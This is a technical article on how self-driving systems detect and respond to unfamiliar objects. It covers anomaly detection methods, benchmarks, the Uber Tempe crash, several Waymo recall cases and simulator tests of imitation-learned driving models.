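energy = −log(e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(z_K))

The energy score is −4.07 for the armchair and −14.07 for the unmistakable car, and a higher energy means a less familiar input. This works only if unfamiliar objects produce low raw scores. In the toy network they don't. At x = 10 the raw scores are 20 and 10, higher than for any training image, so the energy score would make the armchair look extremely familiar.

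Distance in feature space would catch that case. Before its final scores, a network computes a long list of numbers, or features, which can be written as a vector v. Engineers record the average features μ_c of each known category c, together with a matrix Σ that describes how the features vary, and measure how far a new input lies from the nearest category:

distance = min over c of √((v − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − μ_c))

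With one feature, this distance is the number of standard deviations from the average. If x averages 1.5 in training with a standard deviation of 0.75, the armchair is more than 11 standard deviations away. But harmless new things can be just as far from the average. Chan and colleagues found that this method did poorly when road surfaces differed from those in the training data.

Blum and colleagues tried a more flexible version, in which a second network learns how densely the training data fill each part of feature space. They tested it on street scenes with foreign objects pasted in. Its best variant scored 78.9 out of 100 in March 2019. In June, after the team had improved how new objects were blended into the scenes, it scored only 41.9, probably because it had been detecting, in part, that the objects looked pasted.

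Engineers can also build on D'Amour and colleagues' finding by training several copies of a network and looking for inputs on which they disagree. Nekrasov and colleagues got their best result by doing this with three copies of a lidar network, but the result was still poor because each copy was so confident in its ordinary labels.

The largest early gains came from training the network on examples of strange objects. The best method in Chan and colleagues' first comparison trained a network to spread its probabilities evenly when shown unrelated objects, so that high entropy became a learned sign of them. For their examples, Li, Xiang and colleagues first used the leftover objects in their lidar data, such as rubbish bins and parking meters, and scored 2.09 out of 100 on one test. The network had apparently learned to find only those kinds of object. Their final system, which scored 74.24,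 gave the leftovers only soft labels, used an energy-type score with learned corrections, and trained on artificial lumps made by raising patches of road surface into random smooth shapes.

### Flagging pixels

The methods above can score a whole box, but a detector that never proposed a box around the armchair has nothing to score. Anomaly segmentation avoids this by scoring every pixel. A segmentation network assigns category probabilities p(k, i, j) to the pixel at position (i, j), and the simplest anomaly map is

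A(i, j) = 1 − max over k of p(k, i, j)

Software then groups neighbouring high-scoring pixels into regions. *LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026) uses this map as a first pass. Patches that score above 0.1 go to a small additional branch of the network, which analyses them with their surroundings and outlines any anomaly. An object that scored 0.064, as the armchair did, would fall below the cut-off and probably go unnoticed.

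Mu and colleagues also point out that earlier training methods were biased towards odd textures. Researchers usually made artificial anomalies by pasting objects from general photo collections into street scenes, so networks learned to detect unusual textures. But a traffic cone or a rubbish bin has a familiar texture and is still a hazard in the middle of a lane. The team made over 6,000 training images by cutting such objects out of the background of street scenes and moving them onto the road. Adding these images raised the system's score on one test from 92.08 to 94.13. In one failure case, the system still flagged distant mountains as anomalies because its training scenes had contained nothing like them.

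### Detecting obstacles without naming them

A car can avoid an armchair without identifying it, because lidar measures where surfaces are and software can look for anything that sticks up from the road. *CODA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes one such procedure, built to search driving logs for unusual objects. The software fits a surface to the ground and removes the lidar points that lie on it. It then groups the remaining points by comparing neighbouring laser beams. If two neighbouring points are at a similar distance, the line between them runs across the beams, and the software assigns them to one object. If one point is much farther away, the line runs almost along the beam, and the software treats them as separate objects. It then marks each group with a box in the camera image.

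The full procedure then discards whatever a camera network labels as background or as a common road user. On 309 scenes chosen without using it, the procedure found 44.9 per cent of the large unusual objects and 23.8 per cent of the medium-sized ones, counting a box as correct if it overlapped the true one by at least half. A standard detector found only 8.3 and 6.7 per cent, but the full procedure still missed more than half of the objects in each group.

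Occupancy networks divide the space around the car into small cubes and estimate the probability that something solid fills each one. The planner then avoids cubes with a high probability, whatever is in them. Engineers usually derive the training labels from lidar, so an occupancy network tends to miss what lidar misses. It can also fail on unfamiliar shapes because it learns from examples.

Thin objects are hard for all these methods to detect. Lidar beams spaced 0.2 degrees apart vertically are about 17 centimetres apart at 50 metres, so a horizontal chain can hang between two of them. In an occupancy network with 40-centimetre cubes, the chain fills a tiny part of each cube it crosses. Removing the ground points tends to remove low objects too. The CODA procedure removes tin cans and small branches on purpose, but it can also remove a brick, and Nekrasov and colleagues warn that ground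 removal misses many small objects. Glass lets most of the laser light through, and a polished surface may reflect it away from the sensor.

The opposite problem is that many solid-looking things are harmless. Steam from a manhole, a drifting plastic bag and long grass at the roadside can all return laser light, and a car cannot brake hard for all of them. So even a system that detects obstacles without classifying them has to estimate what a collision would do, and that estimate can be wrong.

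### Road-anomaly benchmarks

Several public tests measure how well these methods work. Fishyscapes, which Blum and colleagues launched in 2019, has one set of street scenes with objects such as cows, sofas and boats pasted in, and another of real photographs with small items on the road. SegmentMeIfYouCan, from 2021, uses only real photographs. Its anomaly track has 100 images from the web, with 26 kinds of strange object anywhere in the picture. Its obstacle track has 327 images of 31 kinds of object on the road, including stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps. Nekrasov and colleagues' STU, from 2025, is a similar test for lidar, mostly using objects that the team placed on quiet roads, such as buckets, chairs and surfboards.

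All three use average precision, which here measures how well a method ranks individual anomalous pixels or lidar points above all others. A perfect ranking scores 100, and random guessing scores the percentage of pixels or points that are anomalous, which is only 0.3 on Fishyscapes' real photographs.

| Test | Simple confidence score at launch | Best method at launch | Best score by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
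| Fishyscapes, pasted objects | 12.9 | 62.1 | 97.97 |
| Fishyscapes, real objects | 1.8 | 34.3 | 93.55 |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomalies | 28.0 | 85.5 | 96.59 |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacles | 15.7 | 85.1 | 95.29 |
| STU, lidar | 0.95 | 5.17 | 61.31 |

The recent camera figures come from Mu and colleagues' comparison. Their own system scores highest on pasted objects and anomalies, PixOOD on Fishyscapes' real photographs, and MultiShiftSeg (2024) on obstacles. Results from 2025 were already close, and *OoDDINO* (2025) reports 95.26 and 93.12 on the two Fishyscapes sets. The newer Fishyscapes figures probably come from small public image sets rather than the hidden ones used in 2019, so the improvement there is less certain than it looks.

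Some methods now need no special training. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) combines an existing segmentation network with CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, and reports 92.83 on SegmentMeIfYouCan's anomaly validation images. Much of the recent progress may come from using networks already trained on huge, general collections of images. Mu and colleagues' system also starts from such a network, whose training images very probably included plenty of cows. The network is therefore already familiar with the benchmark's objects, even though the driving labels don't cover them. This helps with ordinary debris, but it makes the tests weaker evidence about objects that are also new to the network.

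CODA (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) tests complete detectors on 1,500 scenes containing 5,937 unusual objects, more than 90 per cent of them outside the common categories. The best detector had an average recall of 12.8 per cent, compared with 40.4 per cent on ordinary scenes. Average recall is the share of objects found, averaged over increasingly strict requirements for how closely the detector's boxes must match the objects. Under the loosest requirement, an overlap of half, the best detector found 23.2 per cent. A detector designed to report unknown objects did no better overall. These results are over four years old and the detectors were small, so they are a poor guide to what a current system would miss. Nekrasov and colleagues add that some of CODA's objects, such as traffic cones, may also appear in training data.

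### What a high score leaves untested

A method can rank pixels almost perfectly and still handle objects badly, because large objects contain most of the pixels. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) also reports a score that counts each region equally, whatever its size, and penalises misses and false alarms. The system scores 48.7 out of 100 on SegmentMeIfYouCan's anomalies and 70.1 on its obstacles.

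The lidar results show the gap even more clearly. Li, Xiang and colleagues' system scored 61.31, nearly 12 times the previous record. Yet it found only 25.58 per cent of the objects on the same hidden test, again with a required overlap of half, while one of the simple methods from 2025 had found 26.14 per cent. The new system's main achievement was to cut false alarms. When the threshold was low enough to catch 95 per cent of anomalous points, the older method wrongly flagged 81.49 per cent of ordinary points and the new one only 3.30 per cent. This is a large gain for a car that must avoid constant needless braking, but it doesn't mean the car will detect more unfamiliar objects.

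False alarms are also likely to be a bigger problem on the road than in the tests, because anomalies are rarer there. Every image in SegmentMeIfYouCan's anomaly track contains an anomaly. CODA includes only about one in a thousand scenes from its largest source. At that rate, a detector that caught every real anomaly and raised a false alarm in just 1 per cent of ordinary scenes would raise about 1,000 correct alarms and 10,000 false ones in a million scenes.

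The benchmarks also leave out some difficult cases. STU ignores objects with fewer than five lidar points and anything more than 50 metres away. A car travelling at 110 km/h needs almost 67 metres to stop with the same braking as in the earlier example, so a perfect score would not show that it could stop for a chair on a motorway. *DriveOSS* (2026), a lidar benchmark from October, counts an object outside its 19 categories as an anomaly only if it lies on or right beside the drivable surface. Benches, bus shelters and distant bins are left out of the scoring. This makes labelling more consistent, but it also means that a system isn't penalised for flagging bus shelters as anomalies.

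Speed is another practical limit. Mu and colleagues' system takes 0.07 seconds per image on a powerful graphics card. One of the slower methods they list takes 0.37 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about five metres. None of these tests involves driving, so they cannot show whether the planner would respond correctly when the system flags an object. Chan and colleagues warn that their benchmark cannot certify a system as fit for the road.

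### A pole, and then chains and gates

Two Waymo recalls show what can go wrong in a working robotaxi. In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), even if a software update can fix it.

On 21 May 2024, a Waymo car without passengers was pulling over at low speed in an alley in Phoenix when it hit a wooden utility pole. The crash damaged the car but injured nobody. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) covers 672 vehicles and lists four conditions that all had to hold for such a collision:

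1. The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
2. The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score".
3. The pole was in the car's intended path, for example during a pullover.
4. There was nothing else near the pole that the car would react to and avoid.

Waymo does not define the damage score, but the name suggests an estimate of how much harm a collision would do. If so, the software may have detected the pole but treated it as something like a plastic bag. Poles are one of the 19 standard categories in research, so a pole is hardly a new kind of object. The failure was in the damage estimate, which any system needs to ignore harmless obstacles.

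The list also shows how several safeguards can fail together. If each condition held independently in one case out of a hundred, all four would coincide once in a hundred million cases. But alleys often have no kerbs and have poles standing where cars drive, so the first and third conditions probably tend to occur together. Waymo changed the software, added hard edges around poles to the map, and had updated every car by 6 June.

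The other recall, described in Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), covers 1,212 vehicles whose software could let them hit chains, gates and similar thin barriers. NHTSA had cited seven such collisions between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo reported nine more between February and December 2024. None of the 16 caused an injury.

Waymo attributes the collisions to how the system detected the object "or how the Waymo ADS responded to the detection". The company leaves the field for the cause blank, so an outsider can't tell how many of the chains went undetected and how many the software detected but judged safe to drive through. Better sensors or perception would help with undetected chains but might do nothing for the others.

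Waymo says that software released on 7 November 2024 "significantly reduced" the likelihood of these collisions, but gives no figure. The last listed collision was on 11 December, while the company was still installing the update across its fleet, and the report doesn't state which version that car was running. The report also omits the number of chains and gates that Waymo's cars stopped for or avoided, so readers can't calculate an accuracy rate from the 16 collisions.

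## Familiar things misunderstood: school buses, towed trucks, floods and roadworks

Several other failures are more clearly documented than the collisions with chains and gates. In most of them, a driverless car detected something ordinary, such as a pedestrian or a school bus, but then failed at comprehension or projection, the two higher levels of situational awareness.

### A pedestrian whose category kept changing

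On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a wide, lit road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental automated driving system (ADS), and a human operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates accidents without assigning legal blame, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), states that radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was still more than 100 metres away.

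The software sorted objects into vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists and "other", and the category largely determined how it predicted an object would move. It normally assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along that lane. It assigned no goal to an "other" object, so it treated the object as stationary. To predict a path, the software combined the object's goal with its previous positions, but whenever the category changed, it discarded those positions and started again.

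| Seconds before impact | Category | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
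| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The woman was walking across the road the whole time, so software that ignored categories and extended the line through her past positions would probably have predicted a collision seconds earlier. Annotators also struggle to label a person pushing a bicycle, but the ambiguity was dangerous here because the software's prediction of her path depended so heavily on the label. Even the right label might not have been enough, because Uber's software didn't assign pedestrians the goal of crossing when they were away from a crosswalk. It could still have predicted a crossing from her speed if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian.

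The car was travelling at about 20 metres a second (72 km/h). Uber limited automated braking to 7 metres per second squared and also limited how quickly the braking could build up. Under both limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop. It was about 50 metres from the woman when the software first classified her as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact. A correct prediction at that moment would have left just enough room to stop.

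At 1.2 seconds before impact, Uber's automated driving system registered an emergency, which triggered a feature called action suppression. For one second, the system held off braking to give itself time to check the hazard and look for another path, or to let the operator take over. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. The system did not alert the operator when the delay began. When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, a crash was unavoidable. Uber had not designed the system to brake hard just to soften a collision, so it sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 63 km/h. Braking at the permitted 7 metres per second squared from the start of the emergency would probably have cut that to between 30 and 40 km/h.

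The operator had spent much of the trip looking down at her phone. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and gave her distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators weakly and failing to guard against automation complacency, the loss of attention that occurs when a machine usually works. Other factors were Arizona's lax oversight of testing and the pedestrian's decision to cross away from a crosswalk, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgement.

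Uber had therefore made a person its main protection in emergencies, even though people generally perform poorly as monitors, as NTSB (2021) later wrote in a letter to regulators. The letter also criticised Uber for switching off Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking without fully replacing them. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber switched them off because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the Volvo's brakes had no way to rank commands from two systems. The fleet's earlier record gave little warning. In 33 of its 37 previous crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, another vehicle hit Uber's car, and Uber's car was the striking vehicle in only two.

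After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its category changed. It also removed action suppression, allowed hard braking to make a crash less severe and left Volvo's safety systems on. Uber then ran the sensor data from Tempe through the new software and reported that it classified the woman correctly at 88 metres, predicted that she would cross and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. The result is plausible, but the engineers already knew the scene, and the new version included other changes too. The test is better evidence that they had found the faults in this crash than that the car would handle a different one.

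### A pickup truck facing the wrong way

Five years later, prediction failed again in Arizona, this time with a vehicle in a very odd position. On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards, driving straight along a central turning lane while the pickup stuck out at an angle into the ordinary lane to the right. A Waymo car came up behind in that lane and hit the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup.

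Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), which covers 444 vehicles, attributes the collisions to a wrong prediction of the pickup's motion. The pickup was being towed backwards, so its front wheels, which steer, were at the rear. They were turned sharply, which kept the pickup travelling at an angle instead of directly behind the tow truck. Waymo does not say what path the software predicted. A natural guess is that it expected the pickup to move as vehicles normally do, either in the direction it was facing or in line behind the tow truck, and that either path would have left more room than the pickup actually did.

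Both collisions happened at low relative speed and injured nobody. Waymo had a software change ready by 20 December and had installed it on every car by 12 January. The report does not describe the change. It may cover only towed vehicles at odd angles, or it may make predictions rely more on how an object is actually moving, which would also help with a trailer skidding on ice.

Waymo called such a configuration "exceptionally rare", which is probably true, since the tow truck was breaking the rules. But a second car running the same software met the same pickup minutes later and made the same mistake. Another human driver might well have guessed differently about where the pickup was going.

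### Waiting for a bus, then driving on

School buses are very familiar vehicles. When one stops to let children on or off in the United States, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop arm, and other drivers must generally stop and wait. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly slowed or stopped for school buses and then drove on while the buses' signals were still active.

NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a case in Atlanta on 22 September. The car came out of a side street on the bus's right and stopped. It then steered around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, turned left and drove down the bus's other side, past the extended stop arm. Since the car had stopped at first, the error was probably not a simple failure to detect the bus.

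Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles, explains the cause. Waymo had already designed its cars to move out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. After this change, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, or another priority vehicle, and drove the car on to clear the way. Waymo says the problem appeared only with this release.

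A simplified planner shows how a change to prediction can expose an older fault in ranking. (Waymo has not published its own calculations.) Let p be the estimated probability that the car is blocking the bus, and suppose the planner drives on if

p × cost of blocking the bus > cost of passing the bus

Suppose the engineers set the penalty for blocking at 10 and the penalty for passing at 5. If the old prediction network puts p at 0.2, waiting has an expected penalty of 2, so the car waits. If a new network puts p at 0.9 for the same scene, the expected penalty for waiting rises to 9, so the car passes. The planner has not changed. Its penalties were always wrong for a bus with its stop arm out, because a driver must wait even if the bus is blocked. The old network's low estimates hid the error.

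A test of the prediction network alone might not have revealed the problem, and the new method may have been more accurate on average. To find it, engineers would have had to test the whole system on scenes with stopped buses and check that the car stayed where it was.

Waymo's new software no longer ranks clearing the way above waiting for a school bus with its signals on. This is a better repair than correcting the prediction alone, because the car should now wait even when the prediction is wrong. Waymo installed the software between 5 and 17 November, along with other changes to how its cars behave around school buses. The company knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

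The August release may not explain every case. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded six such incidents since May, so at least one apparently happened before that release.

### Did the repair work?

Austin's school district (Austin ISD) soon concluded that Waymo's software updates had not stopped its cars from illegally passing school buses. The district's letter to Waymo dated 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), reports 19 violations since the school year began. Five happened after 5 November, when Waymo wrote that the updates were in place. In one of these, a Waymo car drove past a stopped bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo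 stop operating during the hours children travel to and from school.

Those five cases are weaker evidence against the repair than they seem, because Waymo was still installing it until 17 November, so some of the cars may not have had it. The company refused to suspend service. It said the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

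School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that in early December the district lent Waymo a car park and seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour test with two of its cars. Two or three more violations followed, which are harder to dismiss than the earlier ones, and the total reached 24 by mid-January. The test included the buses and their flashing lights but little of the traffic usually around them, so it may have lacked whatever caused the remaining failures.

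At least one of those failures had a different cause, a wrong answer from a human. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin met a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a question to a remote human assistant in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus, one of them following the Waymo.

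Retraining the software to recognise buses would not have helped much, because it had stopped the car and sent a person the right question. The person answered wrongly, and the car acted on the answer even though the bus's signals were still on. Waymo could have required a second check before letting an answer override those signals. The month before, NHTSA had asked Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) to explain when the software or a remote assistant may decide to pass a stopped school bus.

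Another Waymo car passed an Austin bus on 25 March while children were boarding, and the board added the case to its investigation (Talk1370, 2026). The board has not yet determined a probable cause for any of the incidents. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall's remedy works, covering 2,895 vehicles. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency as finding that "a majority of incidents" came after the remedy date. The published counts do not show such a majority, since Austin had recorded 19 violations by 20 November 2025 and only five more by mid-January. The agency may have many unpublished reports or count incidents differently.

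Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. In Austin, the lack of citations is fairly good evidence of progress, because all 519 of the school district's buses have cameras that record passing vehicles. But the period includes the summer holidays, and in other places a car can pass a bus without anyone issuing a citation, as with the first event in Waymo's recall chronology.

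The counts also don't show whether Waymo's cars are better than human drivers. Austin's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers, far more than Waymo's 24, but human drivers also vastly outnumber Waymo's cars. A fair comparison needs the number of stopped buses that each group met. NHTSA asked Waymo for its figure in December 2025. That figure would let anyone calculate the cars' context accuracy around school buses before and after the repair.

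### Slowing down for a flood

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 mph (64 km/h). The software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car only slowed down and drove in. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers 3,791 vehicles, warns that a car can lose control in such water.

The car had detected the water and registered that it might be impassable, but responded as if it were a large puddle. Depth is hard to judge because water hides the road beneath it. A detailed map could help, since still water is level and the map may record how far the road dips. Stopping on a fast road is also risky because a driver behind may not expect it, which may be why the software only slowed the car. Waymo does not explain the choice in its report.

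The company's first remedy narrowed the ODD without changing that choice. On the day of the incident, Waymo began using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off fast roads when and where flooding was more likely. When it filed the report in May, it was still developing a final remedy.

Restricting the ODD is quick and doesn't require the software to judge water depth, but it works only if the company can predict where the water will be. About two weeks after the recall, Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas, SFist (2026) reported. The restrictions had evidently not kept every car away from floods, so the software still needed a way to determine when to stop.

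### Freeway roadworks

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. The following April, its cars drove past signs closing freeway ramps in Phoenix and into roadworks, once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. The road authorities had planned these closures, so Waymo could in principle have put them on its maps. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars were warned of closures and responded to them.

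On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active roadworks. Waymo stopped its freeway service again the next day. Elliot Slade, a passenger that month, told CBS News that his car sped up despite construction signs, lights and police in the distance.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, gives two reasons: the software wrongly prioritised avoiding other dangers on the freeway "and/or" did not recognise the roadworks. A car that does not recognise roadworks needs better perception or comprehension, while one that recognises them but drives in to avoid something else, perhaps a slow vehicle ahead, needs a different ranking of dangers. This wording leaves it unclear how many of the 13 cars had each fault, although Waymo says that those in Phoenix did not recognise the closure signs.

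Waymo's new software improved recognition of roadworks, gave them more weight relative to other freeway hazards and slowed the car when it might be in a construction zone. The last change is useful because it works even when the software hasn't confirmed that there are roadworks. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and gave remote assistants more ways to help. It began returning cars to freeways on 25 June and finished the update by 29 June.

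On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles running a traffic break on Interstate 280. In a traffic break, officers drive slowly across the lanes to hold back the vehicles behind them. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, describes video of an officer swerving in front of the Waymo to make it slow down. The software may well have detected the patrol vehicles and treated them as slow traffic to overtake, but neither Waymo nor the state has published an explanation.

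California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard" to public safety. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the DMV complained that the November incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action for those in May. To return, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to roadworks, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

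The order applies only in California, but Waymo also suspended commercial freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that the company gave no date for resuming them and was continuing freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel. Waymo said the Route 101 incident involved no collision or injuries. But lane closures protect workers on foot, and whether any of them are in the way when a car drives in is partly luck.

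### Novelty or a badly ranked rule?

One way to separate the two is to ask whether the car would have done the right thing if its picture of the scene had been correct. With the towed pickup, it probably would have, because an ordinary planner given the right prediction would have braked or moved over. The pickup is also the only case in which the object itself behaved in a truly strange way, so it best fits the usual idea of an edge case.

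In the Tempe crash, better perception would have helped until about two seconds before impact. After that, the car would have waited one second and not braked hard even if it had perceived the scene perfectly, because Uber had put avoiding false alarms ahead of reducing the force of a crash. People crossing away from a crosswalk are a familiar sight on city roads, but Uber's designers had made no provision for them.

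The school bus and flood failures are more clearly about ranking. A correct prediction would have kept a car waiting behind the bus, but so would a sound rule, whatever the software predicted. In the flood, the software already had the most important fact, but the car drove on. More recordings of buses or water might improve the software's estimates, but would not by themselves establish how it should weigh them. Koopman's definition counts all of these as edge cases because the cars made mistakes, which makes it easy to overlook how ordinary most of the situations were.

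The distinction also affects how widely a fix is likely to work. A corrected rule for school buses can apply on every street where the software recognises the bus and its signals, though it still depends on correct inputs, as the remote assistant's wrong answer in Austin showed. Better recognition of roadworks may not extend to layouts of cones and signs that look different from those in the training data.

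The failures tend to cluster because the cars share software and often meet the same hazard. Two cars hit the same pickup, and the 13 freeway incursions in Waymo's recall report happened on only three dates. Treating them as 13 independent failures would overstate how much they reveal about different kinds of roadworks. A fleet can also go months without an incursion and then have seven in a day, so miles without an incursion after a repair are weaker evidence that it worked than they would be if failures were independent. Waymo's cars had been back on freeways for more than four months when three of them drove into the closure near Burlingame.

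## What controlled tests show about learned driving

After a real incident, it is hard to tell which part of the scene the car's software depended on, because nobody can replay that scene with only one object changed. Researchers can do this in a simulator. Most of the models they have tested learned to drive by imitation.

### Learning by imitation

Imitation learning trains a network to copy a skilled driver from recordings. The network plans a path from what the sensors recorded at one moment, and the loss grows with the distance between that path and the one the driver took next. The driver can be a person or, in a simulator, a program that is given the exact position of every road user.

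The recordings contain only situations the teacher's own driving led to, so they rarely show how to steer back after a drift. As in the earlier example of a car half a metre off course, each small error therefore makes the next more likely, a problem engineers call compounding error.

In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how costly it can be. Suppose a trip has T steps and a mistake costs at most 1 per step. In situations that the teacher's driving leads to, the network makes a mistake with probability ε at each step. If mistakes had no after-effects, they would add at most εT to the expected cost of the trip. For imitation, Ross and Bagnell could guarantee only that

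network's expected cost ≤ teacher's expected cost + εT²

The extra factor of T comes from the steps after the first mistake. The chance that the first mistake happens at any given step is at most ε. After it, the car may be in unfamiliar situations, where the error rate ε no longer applies, and in the worst case it incurs the full cost at every remaining step. The first mistake can happen at any of T steps, and at most T costly steps follow, which gives T × ε × T.

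With ε = 0.0001 and T = 1,000, or 50 seconds at 20 steps a second, εT is 0.1 and εT², the upper bound, is 100. A car that never recovers from its first mistake spends an average of about 48 steps off course, because it has a 9.5 per cent chance of making a mistake and, when it does, about half the trip is left on average. If the car gets back on course within 20 steps, the average falls to about 2. Halving the recovery time therefore reduces the average time off course about as much as halving the error rate.

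The usual remedy is to let the network drive, record where it ends up and have the teacher supply the right action for those situations. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) applies this idea to SimLingo, a driving model built on a network that handles images and text, and concentrates on routes where SimLingo drives badly. The method adds examples of situations that the network's errors lead to on the training routes, but not of kinds of obstacles that those routes don't contain.

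*BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists SimLingo's driving score as 85 out of 100 on Bench2Drive, a test with short routes, and 22 on Longest6 v2, whose routes are about ten times as long. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction. A car that keeps 85 per cent of its score on each of ten short stretches ends with 0.85¹⁰, or about 20 per cent, even if no mistake leads to another. A steady rate of mistakes could therefore explain most of the drop, so the drop alone doesn't show that errors compound.

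### Shortcuts

The other common problem is shortcut learning, in which a network relies on a cue that goes with the right answer in the training data but isn't the reason for it. If every blocked lane in the data has orange cones beside it, a network can learn to change lanes in response to cones without learning anything about blocked lanes.

In imitation learning, a shortcut often takes the form of causal confusion, in which the network treats something that merely accompanies or results from the driver's action as its cause. For example, a car that is standing still in a recording is nearly always still standing a tenth of a second later, so a network that receives the car's current speed can match the recordings well by staying stopped whenever the speed is zero. Such a network may never pull away when the light turns green. The same problem can arise when the teacher has information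 the network lacks. If the teacher brakes for a pedestrian hidden from the camera, the network can only connect the braking with something else in the picture. *LEAD* (2026) reports that mismatches between teacher and learner measurably limit how well models drive in simulation.

Testing on held-out recordings doesn't expose a shortcut, because the cue and the real reason occur together there, just as they do in the training recordings. To expose it, testers have to separate the two deliberately.

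### One hundred pairs of routes

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tests driving models in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Earlier CARLA tests mostly reused the kinds of scenario that the models had trained on, so a model could score well from memory. *Fail2Drive* uses 100 pairs of short routes, 219 metres long on average. Both routes in a pair have the same location, road layout and traffic, but one has a standard CARLA situation or an ordinary drive, and the other has one of 17 new kinds of scenario. If a car stops for a pedestrian on the first route but hits a pig at the same spot on the second, it most likely failed because the obstacle was unfamiliar.

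To check that the new routes were solvable, the team extended PDMLite, a rule-based program that reads exact positions from the simulator. It finished 97.0 per cent of the familiar routes and 95.3 per cent of the unfamiliar ones in time and without an infraction. Its designers knew the scenarios in advance, so the result is not evidence that hand-written rules generalise better than learned ones.

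The team then ran each of seven learned models three times. Six drive from camera images, and one of those also uses lidar. The seventh, PlanT 2.0, receives the exact positions of objects from the simulator, so it only has to plan.

| Model | Success on familiar routes | Success on unfamiliar routes | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 39.1% | 31.4% | 19.7% |
| UniAD | 36.3% | 27.6% | 24.0% |
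| Orion | 52.0% | 46.0% | 11.5% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% | 19.8% |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% |
| TransFuser++ (camera and lidar) | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 (exact positions) | 85.0% | 58.0% | 31.8% |

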